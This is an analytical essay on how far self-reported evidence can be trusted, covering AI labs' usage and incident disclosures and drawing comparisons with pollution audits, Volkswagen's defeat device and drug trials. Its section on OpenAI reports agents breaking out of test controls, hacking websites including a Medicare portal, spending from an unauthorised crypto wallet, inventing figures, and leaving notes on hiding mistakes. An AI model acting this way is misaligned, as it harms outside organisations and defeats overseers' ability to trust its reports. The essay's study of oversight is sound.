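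To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Anthropic defined the gain on each task as the natural logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with it. A task that falls from 60 minutes to 12 has a gain of ln(60/12), or about 1.61. Anthropic weighted each gain by the share of the occupation's working time spent on the task, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of US wages. Tasks that didn't appear in the sample counted as zero. By this calculation, if the whole economy adopted current AI over ten years, it would add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity, about as much as total growth since 2019.

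Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The developers' own estimates, made with much more information about the work, had a correlation of 0.50. Claude's result is respectable, but the test covered how long programming tasks take people, not how much time a conversation with Claude had saved.

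The main weakness is that Claude has no information about what happens after the conversation. Suppose the user in the 60-minute example spends 12 minutes with Claude, finds the answer useless and does the whole job by hand. The work has taken 72 minutes, so the true gain is ln(60/72), or about −0.18, but Anthropic's method could still record a gain of 1.61. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't count the time people spend checking and refining Claude's work, and that its figures probably overstated current savings somewhat. It also noted that randomised trials had usually found smaller savings, from 56% down to below zero, and said that the 1.8% was not a forecast, partly because future models would be better.

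Anthropic lowered the estimate two months later. Its fourth Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 January, drew on a million conversations and a million transcripts from its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. The report added a measure of whether Claude had succeeded at each task. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), allowing for failures reduced the gain from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for chats and 1.0 for the API, where the tasks were harder. The Decoder described this as cutting the forecast roughly in half, which slightly overstates the reductions of 33% and 44%.

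Anthropic deserves credit for allowing for failures, which Oracle's dashboard did not, and for publishing a less impressive number. But the corrected number, like the original, can miss mistakes that users discover later. Anthropic explains that it measures success by asking Claude about each conversation, so a conversation can still count as a success if the user finds a mistake the next morning. Nobody outside the company can test how often that happens, because they would need to contact the users or at least read the transcripts.

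### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In September 2025, OpenAI's own economists published a study of how people around the world use ChatGPT. Aaron Chatterji, the company's economics lead, oversaw the study. That December, Wired reported that some of the people who knew this work best had doubts about its direction.

beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the opening of Wired's article. Four people told Wired, on condition of anonymity, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the team. One of those who left was the economist Tom Cunningham. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn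 between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". An economist who had previously worked with OpenAI also told Wired that the company increasingly published work that glorified its technology.

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, and that the team rigorously analyses both benefits and disruption. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes an internal memo that gives a fuller defence. The memo's writer didn't want to avoid hard subjects, but thought that OpenAI, as the company putting AI into the world, should also "build the solutions". This could be read as a request to the company as a whole or as a condition for publishing research. The request is reasonable, but the condition is less so, because bad news would have to wait until OpenAI had something to offer about it.

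Anonymous complaints from a handful of people are limited evidence, and researchers in any organisation can resent having their work edited. But the complaint is about which studies get published, so readers can't check it by examining the published ones. Every number in a paper on ChatGPT use could be correct while a paper on lost entry-level jobs went unpublished. To check the complaint, someone would need a list of the projects the team started and the reason each one ended.

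### OpenAI's 19 cases of agent misbehaviour

OpenAI has also published a good deal about another kind of harm, in which its own agents do things nobody authorised. It says it looks for such cases partly by having AI models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that a user had become unhappy, and then check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. But many of the most serious cases came from the logs of OpenAI's own training and testing.

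In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their controls and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But it didn't disclose everything. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, an independent record that OpenAI didn't control. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

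OpenAI published those rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six new cases. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes models in training that left notes for later versions of themselves on how to conceal mistakes. One note read, "Be transparent only if asked." Another model couldn't find the earnings figures a task called for, so it invented them.

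By 16 October OpenAI's public list had 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had found or disclosed them only months later. OpenAI added four of the cases that week, all from June, and had learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it on 26 June. OpenAI's systems recorded the model's written reasoning, which included doubts about whether it had permission. OpenAI discovered the incident in September, after the evidence had been in its logs for more than two months.

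That delay looks like neglect rather than concealment, and another case helps explain it. An agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI used a second model to grade the agent's work, and it marked some of the resulting answers as correct without consistently flagging how the agent had got them. A program that scores completed tasks can count a break-in as a success, much as the invoice dashboard counts a payment to the wrong account. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic.

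The Australian government had no such log to read. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. The government did not learn of the breach until September, and *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the wait. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI may not be responsible for the whole delay, because emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays within the government as well.

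The public list of 19 cases also isn't a good guide to how many outsiders these agents affected. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Both figures can be right, because one case can involve many organisations, but someone who saw only the list could easily underestimate the problem.

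### Who decides what comes out, and when

OpenAI decides which of its own cases to publish. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) gives the timetable: six business days for a case that is ready to publish, twelve for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex ones. The complex cases will generally be those that involve third parties, so the people who most need the information may wait longest. The delay can be justified, since publishing details of a security hole before anyone has fixed it invites more attacks. An employee who thinks the reviewers were wrong to hold a case back can appeal to senior leaders, but they are also responsible for OpenAI's revenue.

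The framework is voluntary, and the law adds little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US wouldn't cover these events. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. These reports go to the authorities, not the public, and thousands of agent posts on a dormant wiki don't clearly fall into any of these categories.

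The EU's reporting deadline also runs only from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. If the code had applied to the cryptocurrency payment, the deadline would have run from September, not June. A lab that is slow to read its own logs can therefore report later, so reporting rules also need to require labs to check their logs.

The labs' best answer to these concerns is that only they hold the data, and publishing some of it is better than publishing none. Anthropic similarly says its research institute has information that only the builders of frontier AI possess. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had acted voluntarily because there is no industry-wide standard for disclosure. Without OpenAI's reports, outsiders would probably never have heard about the models' notes to themselves. Disclosure also seems to be getting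 faster. The most recent of the 19 cases happened on 6 October, and OpenAI published it within ten days.

I think the answer is a good reason to welcome these reports, but not to leave the choice to the labs. Labs don't hold all the data. For example, a wiki's edit history exposed one episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about. A partial record can also mislead people who take it for a full one. OpenAI found 27 cases in which a model had written itself instructions to ignore its normal constraints. A researcher there called this relatively infrequent, but readers can't judge that without knowing how many notes OpenAI searched.

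Publishing harm isn't always against a lab's interest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about an OpenAI report on a misbehaving internal model, says that the company kept the report off its official account for fear it would look like self-promotion. A model that breaks out of its test environment is evidently capable as well as dangerous, and some customers will notice the capability.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

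Anthropic has tried to involve outside researchers. In 2025 it began offering economists grants of $10,000 to $50,000 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but the grants don't include access to conversations. In spring 2026 it ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies for Anthropic Insights: a Stanford language technology lab, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR, which ran the timed trials with programmers. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

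Anthropic might not have looked for some of the early results. The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo, whereas earlier research had suggested they mostly kept such work for themselves. METR's preliminary finding that newer models save users more time is better news for Anthropic, but it needs more caution. METR's analysts were independent, but they still relied on Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, as Anthropic did in its own study.

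Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out the terms for independent researchers studying how people use Claude. They could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, which could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude. But Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the runs and had the final say on which data to share, and the researchers did not see any conversations.

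Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed, and told the researchers why each time. These clusters described how users had got round Claude's safeguards. The choice is easy to defend, since publishing them would give others instructions for doing the same, but it also removes some of the best evidence on how well the safeguards work. Anthropic also dropped one whole question from the Oxford results because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading answers.

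The tool can also make Claude look worse than it is. Its instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and if a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something. It may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because it had no caveats. Anthropic therefore warns against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is. It adds that the 2024 accuracy tests covered conversation topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour. So outsiders can use the tool to study what people do with Claude, but can't yet rely on it to measure how often Claude fails its users.

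Privacy will probably make that harder. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the published clusters. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to respond by substantially raising the minimum number of users per cluster, which will protect people better but hide more rare cases.

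The company found the programme slow and expensive to run and has not yet decided how far to expand it. The pilot also left out everyone who uses Claude through a Team or Enterprise plan or the API. Those customers are the most likely to run something like the invoice agent, and outsiders still have no independent study of what it does for those customers.

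## What do self-reported emissions teach?

In many countries, factories and city governments supply the pollution records that regulators use to judge them. A vendor that logs its own AI agent is in a similar position, except that outsiders can also measure pollution. Researchers have done this with repeat visits, road tests and satellites. As a result, there are good estimates of how much self-reporting distorts emissions records, and one large experiment on how to correct them.

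### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state pollution board. As safeguards, an audit team may take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm may audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board can strike off auditors who file false reports.

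But the plant still chooses the auditor and pays the bill. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, some auditors presumably skipped some of the readings. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

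Working with the board, the researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. They left the rest under the old system as a control group.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
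| Repeat measurements | None | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year only |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, called back-checks, testing for the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where the next one would be. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000. Late that year the researchers also sent the college staff to a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors, to see how accurate ordinary audits were.

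The auditors' reports were very inaccurate. The legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit. If the auditors' readings had clustered just below the limit because plants spent just enough on filters to comply, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

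The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying to please a client would have no reason to hide a very low reading. The researchers attribute the gap to auditors writing down a figure just below the limit because it costs less than taking a proper measurement. So some of the false readings probably came from saving effort, and an outsider looking only at the reports could not have distinguished these from readings falsified to please a client.

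Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of their soot and dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with the 14% that the engineers found there.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at their ordinary clients, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from firms that were already more honest joining the scheme.

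### Did the plants get cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Most of the reduction was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the control group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the high readings were real.

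The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The board's enforcement pattern explains this fairly well. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit and changed little.

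### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package and had too few plants to test each part alone. They therefore could not tell whether false audits fell because of random assignment, payment from a central pool, the higher fee, the back-checks, the bonus, or some combination.

Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed then too. In the control group, auditors became more accurate when engineers had recently back-checked one of their clients, though the researchers call this evidence tentative. They could rule out that having more money made auditors do better work everywhere, because the same firms kept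 reporting less pollution at their ordinary clients.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could pay its assigned auditor for a good report. With back-checks but no assignment, an auditor known to be lenient would still attract clients. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor has a reason to skip the work. Their argument is plausible, and it is a reason to be careful about copying only the cheapest part.

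The experiment ran for two years in one state, mostly in one industry. About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a typical year, under either set of rules. The researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but describe both figures as far from definitive.

The matching feature of an AI log is who pays the person who checks it. An AI vendor that hires a firm to certify its logs has the same arrangement as a plant under Gujarat's old rules, and so did SoundThinking when it hired Edgeworth to audit its gunshot alerts. That doesn't mean Edgeworth shaded its results. Gujarat's auditors also had far more room to invent readings than a consultant recalculating percentages from a client's database. But Gujarat's old system already had certification, rotation and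 the threat of striking off, and nearly three readings in ten were still falsely compliant. A buyer should therefore ask who chose the auditor and who can dismiss it, as well as whether it holds a certificate. (Who should pay AI auditors instead is a harder question.)

### Volkswagen's second setting

Gujarat's auditors recorded false emissions readings. Volkswagen's diesel cars produced accurate readings in the laboratory, but those readings were a poor guide to the cars' emissions on the road.

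The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits what a new car may emit. Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software in certain diesel models that detected an emissions test and switched on the full emissions controls only then. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but in normal driving emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The law prohibits such software as a "defeat device". The first official notice, announced in the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covered four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, so cars with this software had been passing the official test for years.

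Outsiders exposed the problem in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University, working with a research group called the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured high emissions from Volkswagen diesels on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the high readings came from both older and newer models, which cleaned their exhaust in different ways. A single faulty part was therefore an unlikely cause. The EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings intended to run only during certification tests.

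An AI vendor could do something similar if it knew when a test would take place. Suppose the buyer and vendor of the invoice agent agree in February to check every payment made in March. The vendor could use a more expensive model in March, or have staff review doubtful invoices, and every entry in the March log would still be true. To prevent this, the buyer and vendor could choose a month at random from those that have already ended. A language model might also behave differently in a test, without being programmed to, if it can tell from the task that it is being tested.

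In one respect, Volkswagen's diesel cars were easier for outsiders to test than many AI systems are. Anyone can get a diesel car and drive it anywhere, and nothing in the car identifies the driver as a researcher. Many AI systems run on the vendor's own servers, and the vendor knows which account each request comes from. Researchers who want to see what ordinary customers see may therefore need to use ordinary accounts.

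### Monitors that run one day in six

The US Clean Air Act limits the amount of fine dust, soot and other particles in outdoor air. Filter-based monitors need staff to collect samples and send them to a laboratory, so the EPA lets many sites run them only one day in six. The EPA estimated in the 1990s that this cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. It publishes the calendar in advance, so anyone can find out which days the monitors will run.

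*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compares satellite measurements of the air on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. Measured particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap rose above 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual standard, and disappeared when the air had recently been clean.

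Zou's best evidence comes from places where nobody had a reason to time pollution around the monitoring schedule. He found no such cycle around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same schedule but tracked pollutants with no legal limit. When regulators shut down a monitor that had measured one day in six, the gap there disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days the monitor would have measured. It is hard to think of a natural cause that would follow the EPA's calendar and stop when a monitor closed.

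It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA penalises whole counties for breaching the standard, so local governments have more reason than any single factory to care about the readings. Zou found that on monitored days they were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. But he estimates that this affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't fully explain the cleaner air on those days.

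The air really was cleaner on the days that counted, and the monitors recorded it correctly. In the terms used for logs, the record had integrity but was a biased sample. Local agencies can also bias the sample by leaving a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US monitors for missing readings when officials expected bad air, and found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. These gaps are probably the closest thing in pollution data to selective logging, because each one could have an innocent cause and only the pattern looks suspicious.

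The sampling schedule plays the same role for AI logs. If the invoice agent's runs are sampled at random, at least nobody can arrange for the bad payments to fall outside the sample. If the vendor keeps full logs only in the last week of each quarter, its staff know when to be careful. Sampling more often may also help. Zou found no significant gap on average around sites that measured every third day, though he found signs of gaming at some of them.

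### Automatic reporting in China

China's central government judges city officials partly on air quality. Until 2012, the cities' own environmental bureaus collected and reported the readings without outside checks, so a bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. From late 2012, the government connected the monitors to a national network that sent readings to the capital in real time and raised an alert when readings from neighbouring stations were inconsistent.

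Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared PM10 readings just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, largely determined a city's official air-quality score. Reported PM10 immediately rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, equal to 35% of the average after the switch. Satellite measurements showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly become worse, and the cities kept the equipment and method they already used for PM10.

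Cities might have timed the switch to hide the jump behind a seasonal fall in pollution, so Greenstone and colleagues looked separately at the 84 cities that switched on the government's deadline. They found an even larger jump. Of the 74 cities with enough data to test individually, 33 showed a statistically significant increase, and under-reporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Online searches for anti-smog masks roughly tripled after the switch. The government was also publicising air pollution at the time, which may have contributed to the rise in searches, but it seems likely that some people had gone without masks because the official figures were too low.

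Chinese cities already had working instruments before the reform. The reform mattered because it took away the local bureau's chance to edit or drop readings before anyone else saw them. An AI agent's log is also automatic, but if it stays on the vendor's server until the vendor exports it, the vendor can still edit or drop entries first. This is one argument for an independent record of what agents do.

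### How cities got around the new system

Some local officials soon found other methods. They sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. The monitors then sent the false readings automatically and without alteration. An agent's log has the same weakness if the software marks a failed payment as completed before writing the entry.

In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose by tender. As in the Gujarat reform, a central body chose and paid the monitors, although the government did not assign them at random. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that city governments then began giving other work to the firm that ran their stations. Among pairs of cities and firms that did any business with each other from 2015 to 2018, a city's own monitoring firm became about 17 percentage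 points more likely to get a new contract in a given quarter, relative to the other five firms. The base rate was 12.5%.

After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3% to 5% less air pollution, but satellite measurements didn't change. The rise in contracts came mainly from cities whose Communist Party secretary was 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion. In the more polluted cities, by a rough estimate, the contracts cancelled out 65% to 130% of the improvement that real-time monitoring had brought elsewhere.

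At a conference in May, the economist Lin Yang questioned whether the pattern proves collusion. In *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, Yang (2026) points out that a city might hire the firm already running its national stations because that is convenient and perhaps cheap. Officials might also have moved pollution away from the area right around a monitor, which would lower the station's reading but not show up in satellite data averaged over ten kilometres. Yang adds that the reform may still have helped, because officials who could once tamper for free now had to award contracts in exchange.

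These objections to the statistics are fair, but at least one case of collusion is well established. In 2018 in Linfen, a city in Shanxi province, officials and the monitoring firm's staff blocked air inlets and sprayed water on sensors, cutting readings by 30% to 50%. The authorities detained 16 people, and a court sentenced the former head of the environmental bureau to two years in prison.

For AI, the Chinese case suggests that it isn't enough to ask who pays for the audit. An auditor that a regulator chooses and pays might still hope to sell the vendor consulting or software, and the vendor would know it. Gujarat's package included repeat measurements by a separate group of engineers, which would have a better chance of catching a captured auditor than payment rules alone.

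### Where the comparison breaks down

All of these findings rest on a measurement that the people under suspicion did not control. That measurement could be quite crude. The satellite that Zou used passed over once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measured squares ten kilometres across, but its data were enough because no county could influence them.

Many AI actions leave no record outside the system that performed them. The invoice agent's payments appear on the bank's list, but when Microsoft's Copilot left a file's name out of the audit log, there was often nowhere else to look it up. The same is true of an answer that a model drafted and discarded, or an agent's reason for rejecting an invoice.

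Delay also makes an AI agent's decisions harder to check than a plant's emissions. A plant that pollutes heavily on Monday will probably still be doing so ten days later, so a second visit is a reasonable check on the first. But an agent makes each decision once, and if an auditor gives it the same invoice ten days later, it may answer differently, perhaps because the vendor has updated the model. Whether or not the new answer matches, it doesn't prove what the agent did the first time.

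Auditors can partly avoid this problem by creating the event themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which a supervisor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. The invoice agent's buyer could plant 50 invoices with wrong bank details and check whether the log records how the agent handled each one. Zack Korman accidentally found the Copilot gap in much the same way, because he knew what he had just asked Copilot to do. This method would miss any kind of failure that nobody thought to plant.

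Partial checks also affect where people put their effort. China's river monitors can detect only pollution that enters the water upstream. He, Wang and Zhang studied officials whose promotions depended on those readings, which gave them a reason to police factories just upstream of a monitor and neglect those downstream. Similarly, if the buyer judged the invoice agent's vendor only on payments that the bank can confirm, the vendor would have good reason to prevent wrong payments, but much less reason to find out how many honest suppliers the agent had refused to pay.

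## What do company-sponsored clinical trials teach?

Drug trials have a real equivalent of value reporting, which emissions records lack because factories don't sell their pollution readings. A drug's maker often designs and pays for the trials that test it, then uses the results both to show regulators what harm the drug does and to persuade doctors to prescribe it. Researchers have been measuring the effects of this conflict of interest since the 1990s, sometimes by comparing what companies told a regulator with what doctors could read in journals.

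### One set of visits, two kinds of evidence

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment, often a dummy pill called a placebo. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors treating them know who is taking which. At each visit, a doctor scores the patient's symptoms and asks whether they have felt different since the last one. The score and the patient's answer go on the same case report form. The scores will show whether the drug works, which is what sells it, and the patients' complaints will show its harms.

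Company staff copy the forms into a database and give each complaint a standard term from a coding dictionary. After the last visit, they find out who took the drug, compare the groups and write a long report for the regulator. Most doctors see only a journal article of a few pages. Detail is lost at each step, as it was between the invoice agent's log and the figure for hours saved.

### Do sponsors get better results?

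In 2017, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 studies that compared company-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. The studies covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Lundh and colleagues wrote the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence.

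Company-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of 100 independently funded trials found that a product worked, about 76 of 100 company-sponsored trials would. Company-sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For harms the ratio was 1.37, but only four papers had data, and the interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

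Researchers call this pattern sponsorship bias. Lundh and colleagues checked whether companies run worse trials. They found no difference in the standard warning signs, such as predictable allocation of patients and poor follow-up, and company-sponsored trials were better at blinding. They concluded that there is an industry bias that the usual checklists can't detect.

Part of the gap may instead reflect good judgement about what to test, since companies spend money mainly on products they expect to work. A company can also run a sound trial against a weak rival, or run one and never publish it, and a checklist for published trials would miss both. The ratios can't separate these causes. Cochrane also found that the written conclusions of company-sponsored trials agreed with the trials' own results less often than those of other trials (risk ratio 0.83). That finding is harder to explain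 innocently, although it comes from only six papers.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both shares are probably higher than in trials generally, because doctors have more reason to cite a trial of a treatment that works.

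### What the journals left out

To sell a new drug in the US, a company has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives each trial's plan, called the protocol, before the trial starts. The company therefore can't hide a disappointing trial from the agency or quietly change what the trial was meant to measure.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues used these files to look up 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, then searched for the matching journal articles. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) did the same for four antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013.

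| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, in the FDA's view | 38 | 15 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 15 |
| of which journals reported openly | 3 | 7 |
| of which articles made to look positive | 11 | 2 |
| of which nobody published | 22 | 6 |
| Average effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

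For the older drugs, a doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs' effects, measured in standard deviations of the patients' scores, also looked about a third larger than they were. The drugs still worked to some degree. Psychiatric News pointed out that the FDA had seen all the data before approving them, and each drug beat the placebo when the researchers combined its trials.

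The 2008 study couldn't determine who was responsible for the missing articles. Companies may not have submitted them, or journals may have rejected them because studies of ineffective drugs seemed uninteresting.

Reporting was better for the newer drugs. Journals openly reported 47% of their negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs, whose trials the later paper counted slightly differently. For the two drugs approved in 2013, the published record matched the FDA's. But the FDA had seven trials of another drug, vilazodone, two of them positive. Journals published those two and none of the other five, which a later review article called "astonishingly unfavorable".

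The two newer trials in the table that looked positive in print both tested desvenlafaxine, and each had failed on its own. The company's researchers published them only as a combined analysis, which used a different statistical method for patients who had dropped out and found a significant result. The separate failures appeared on the fifth page of the results section and not in the summary.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

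A trial's protocol should name the primary outcome (the main measure of whether the treatment works) and any secondary outcomes. By the usual test, a useless drug has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" difference on any one measure. With 14 independent measures, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Researchers who pick their main measure after seeing the results, a practice called outcome switching, can therefore often report a success that is only luck.

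In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared changes to their outcomes. The articles correctly reported 76% of planned primary outcomes and 55% of planned secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without saying they were new.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Both said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although their articles included unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also replied that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan, a comparison that took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

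Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a better objection when they wrote that plans can turn out to be wrong and that specifying everything in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". This is a good reason to let researchers change a plan, which the reporting guideline that COMPare applied already does, as long as the article declares and explains the change.

COMPare covered all trials in those journals, whoever paid for them, and did not judge whether each change made the treatment look better. Its figures suggest that outcome switching is common in medical research generally, perhaps because academics also want publishable results, but they aren't evidence about company sponsorship in particular.

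### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on teenagers with major depression. The trial, known as Study 329, randomly assigned 275 of them to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo. Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

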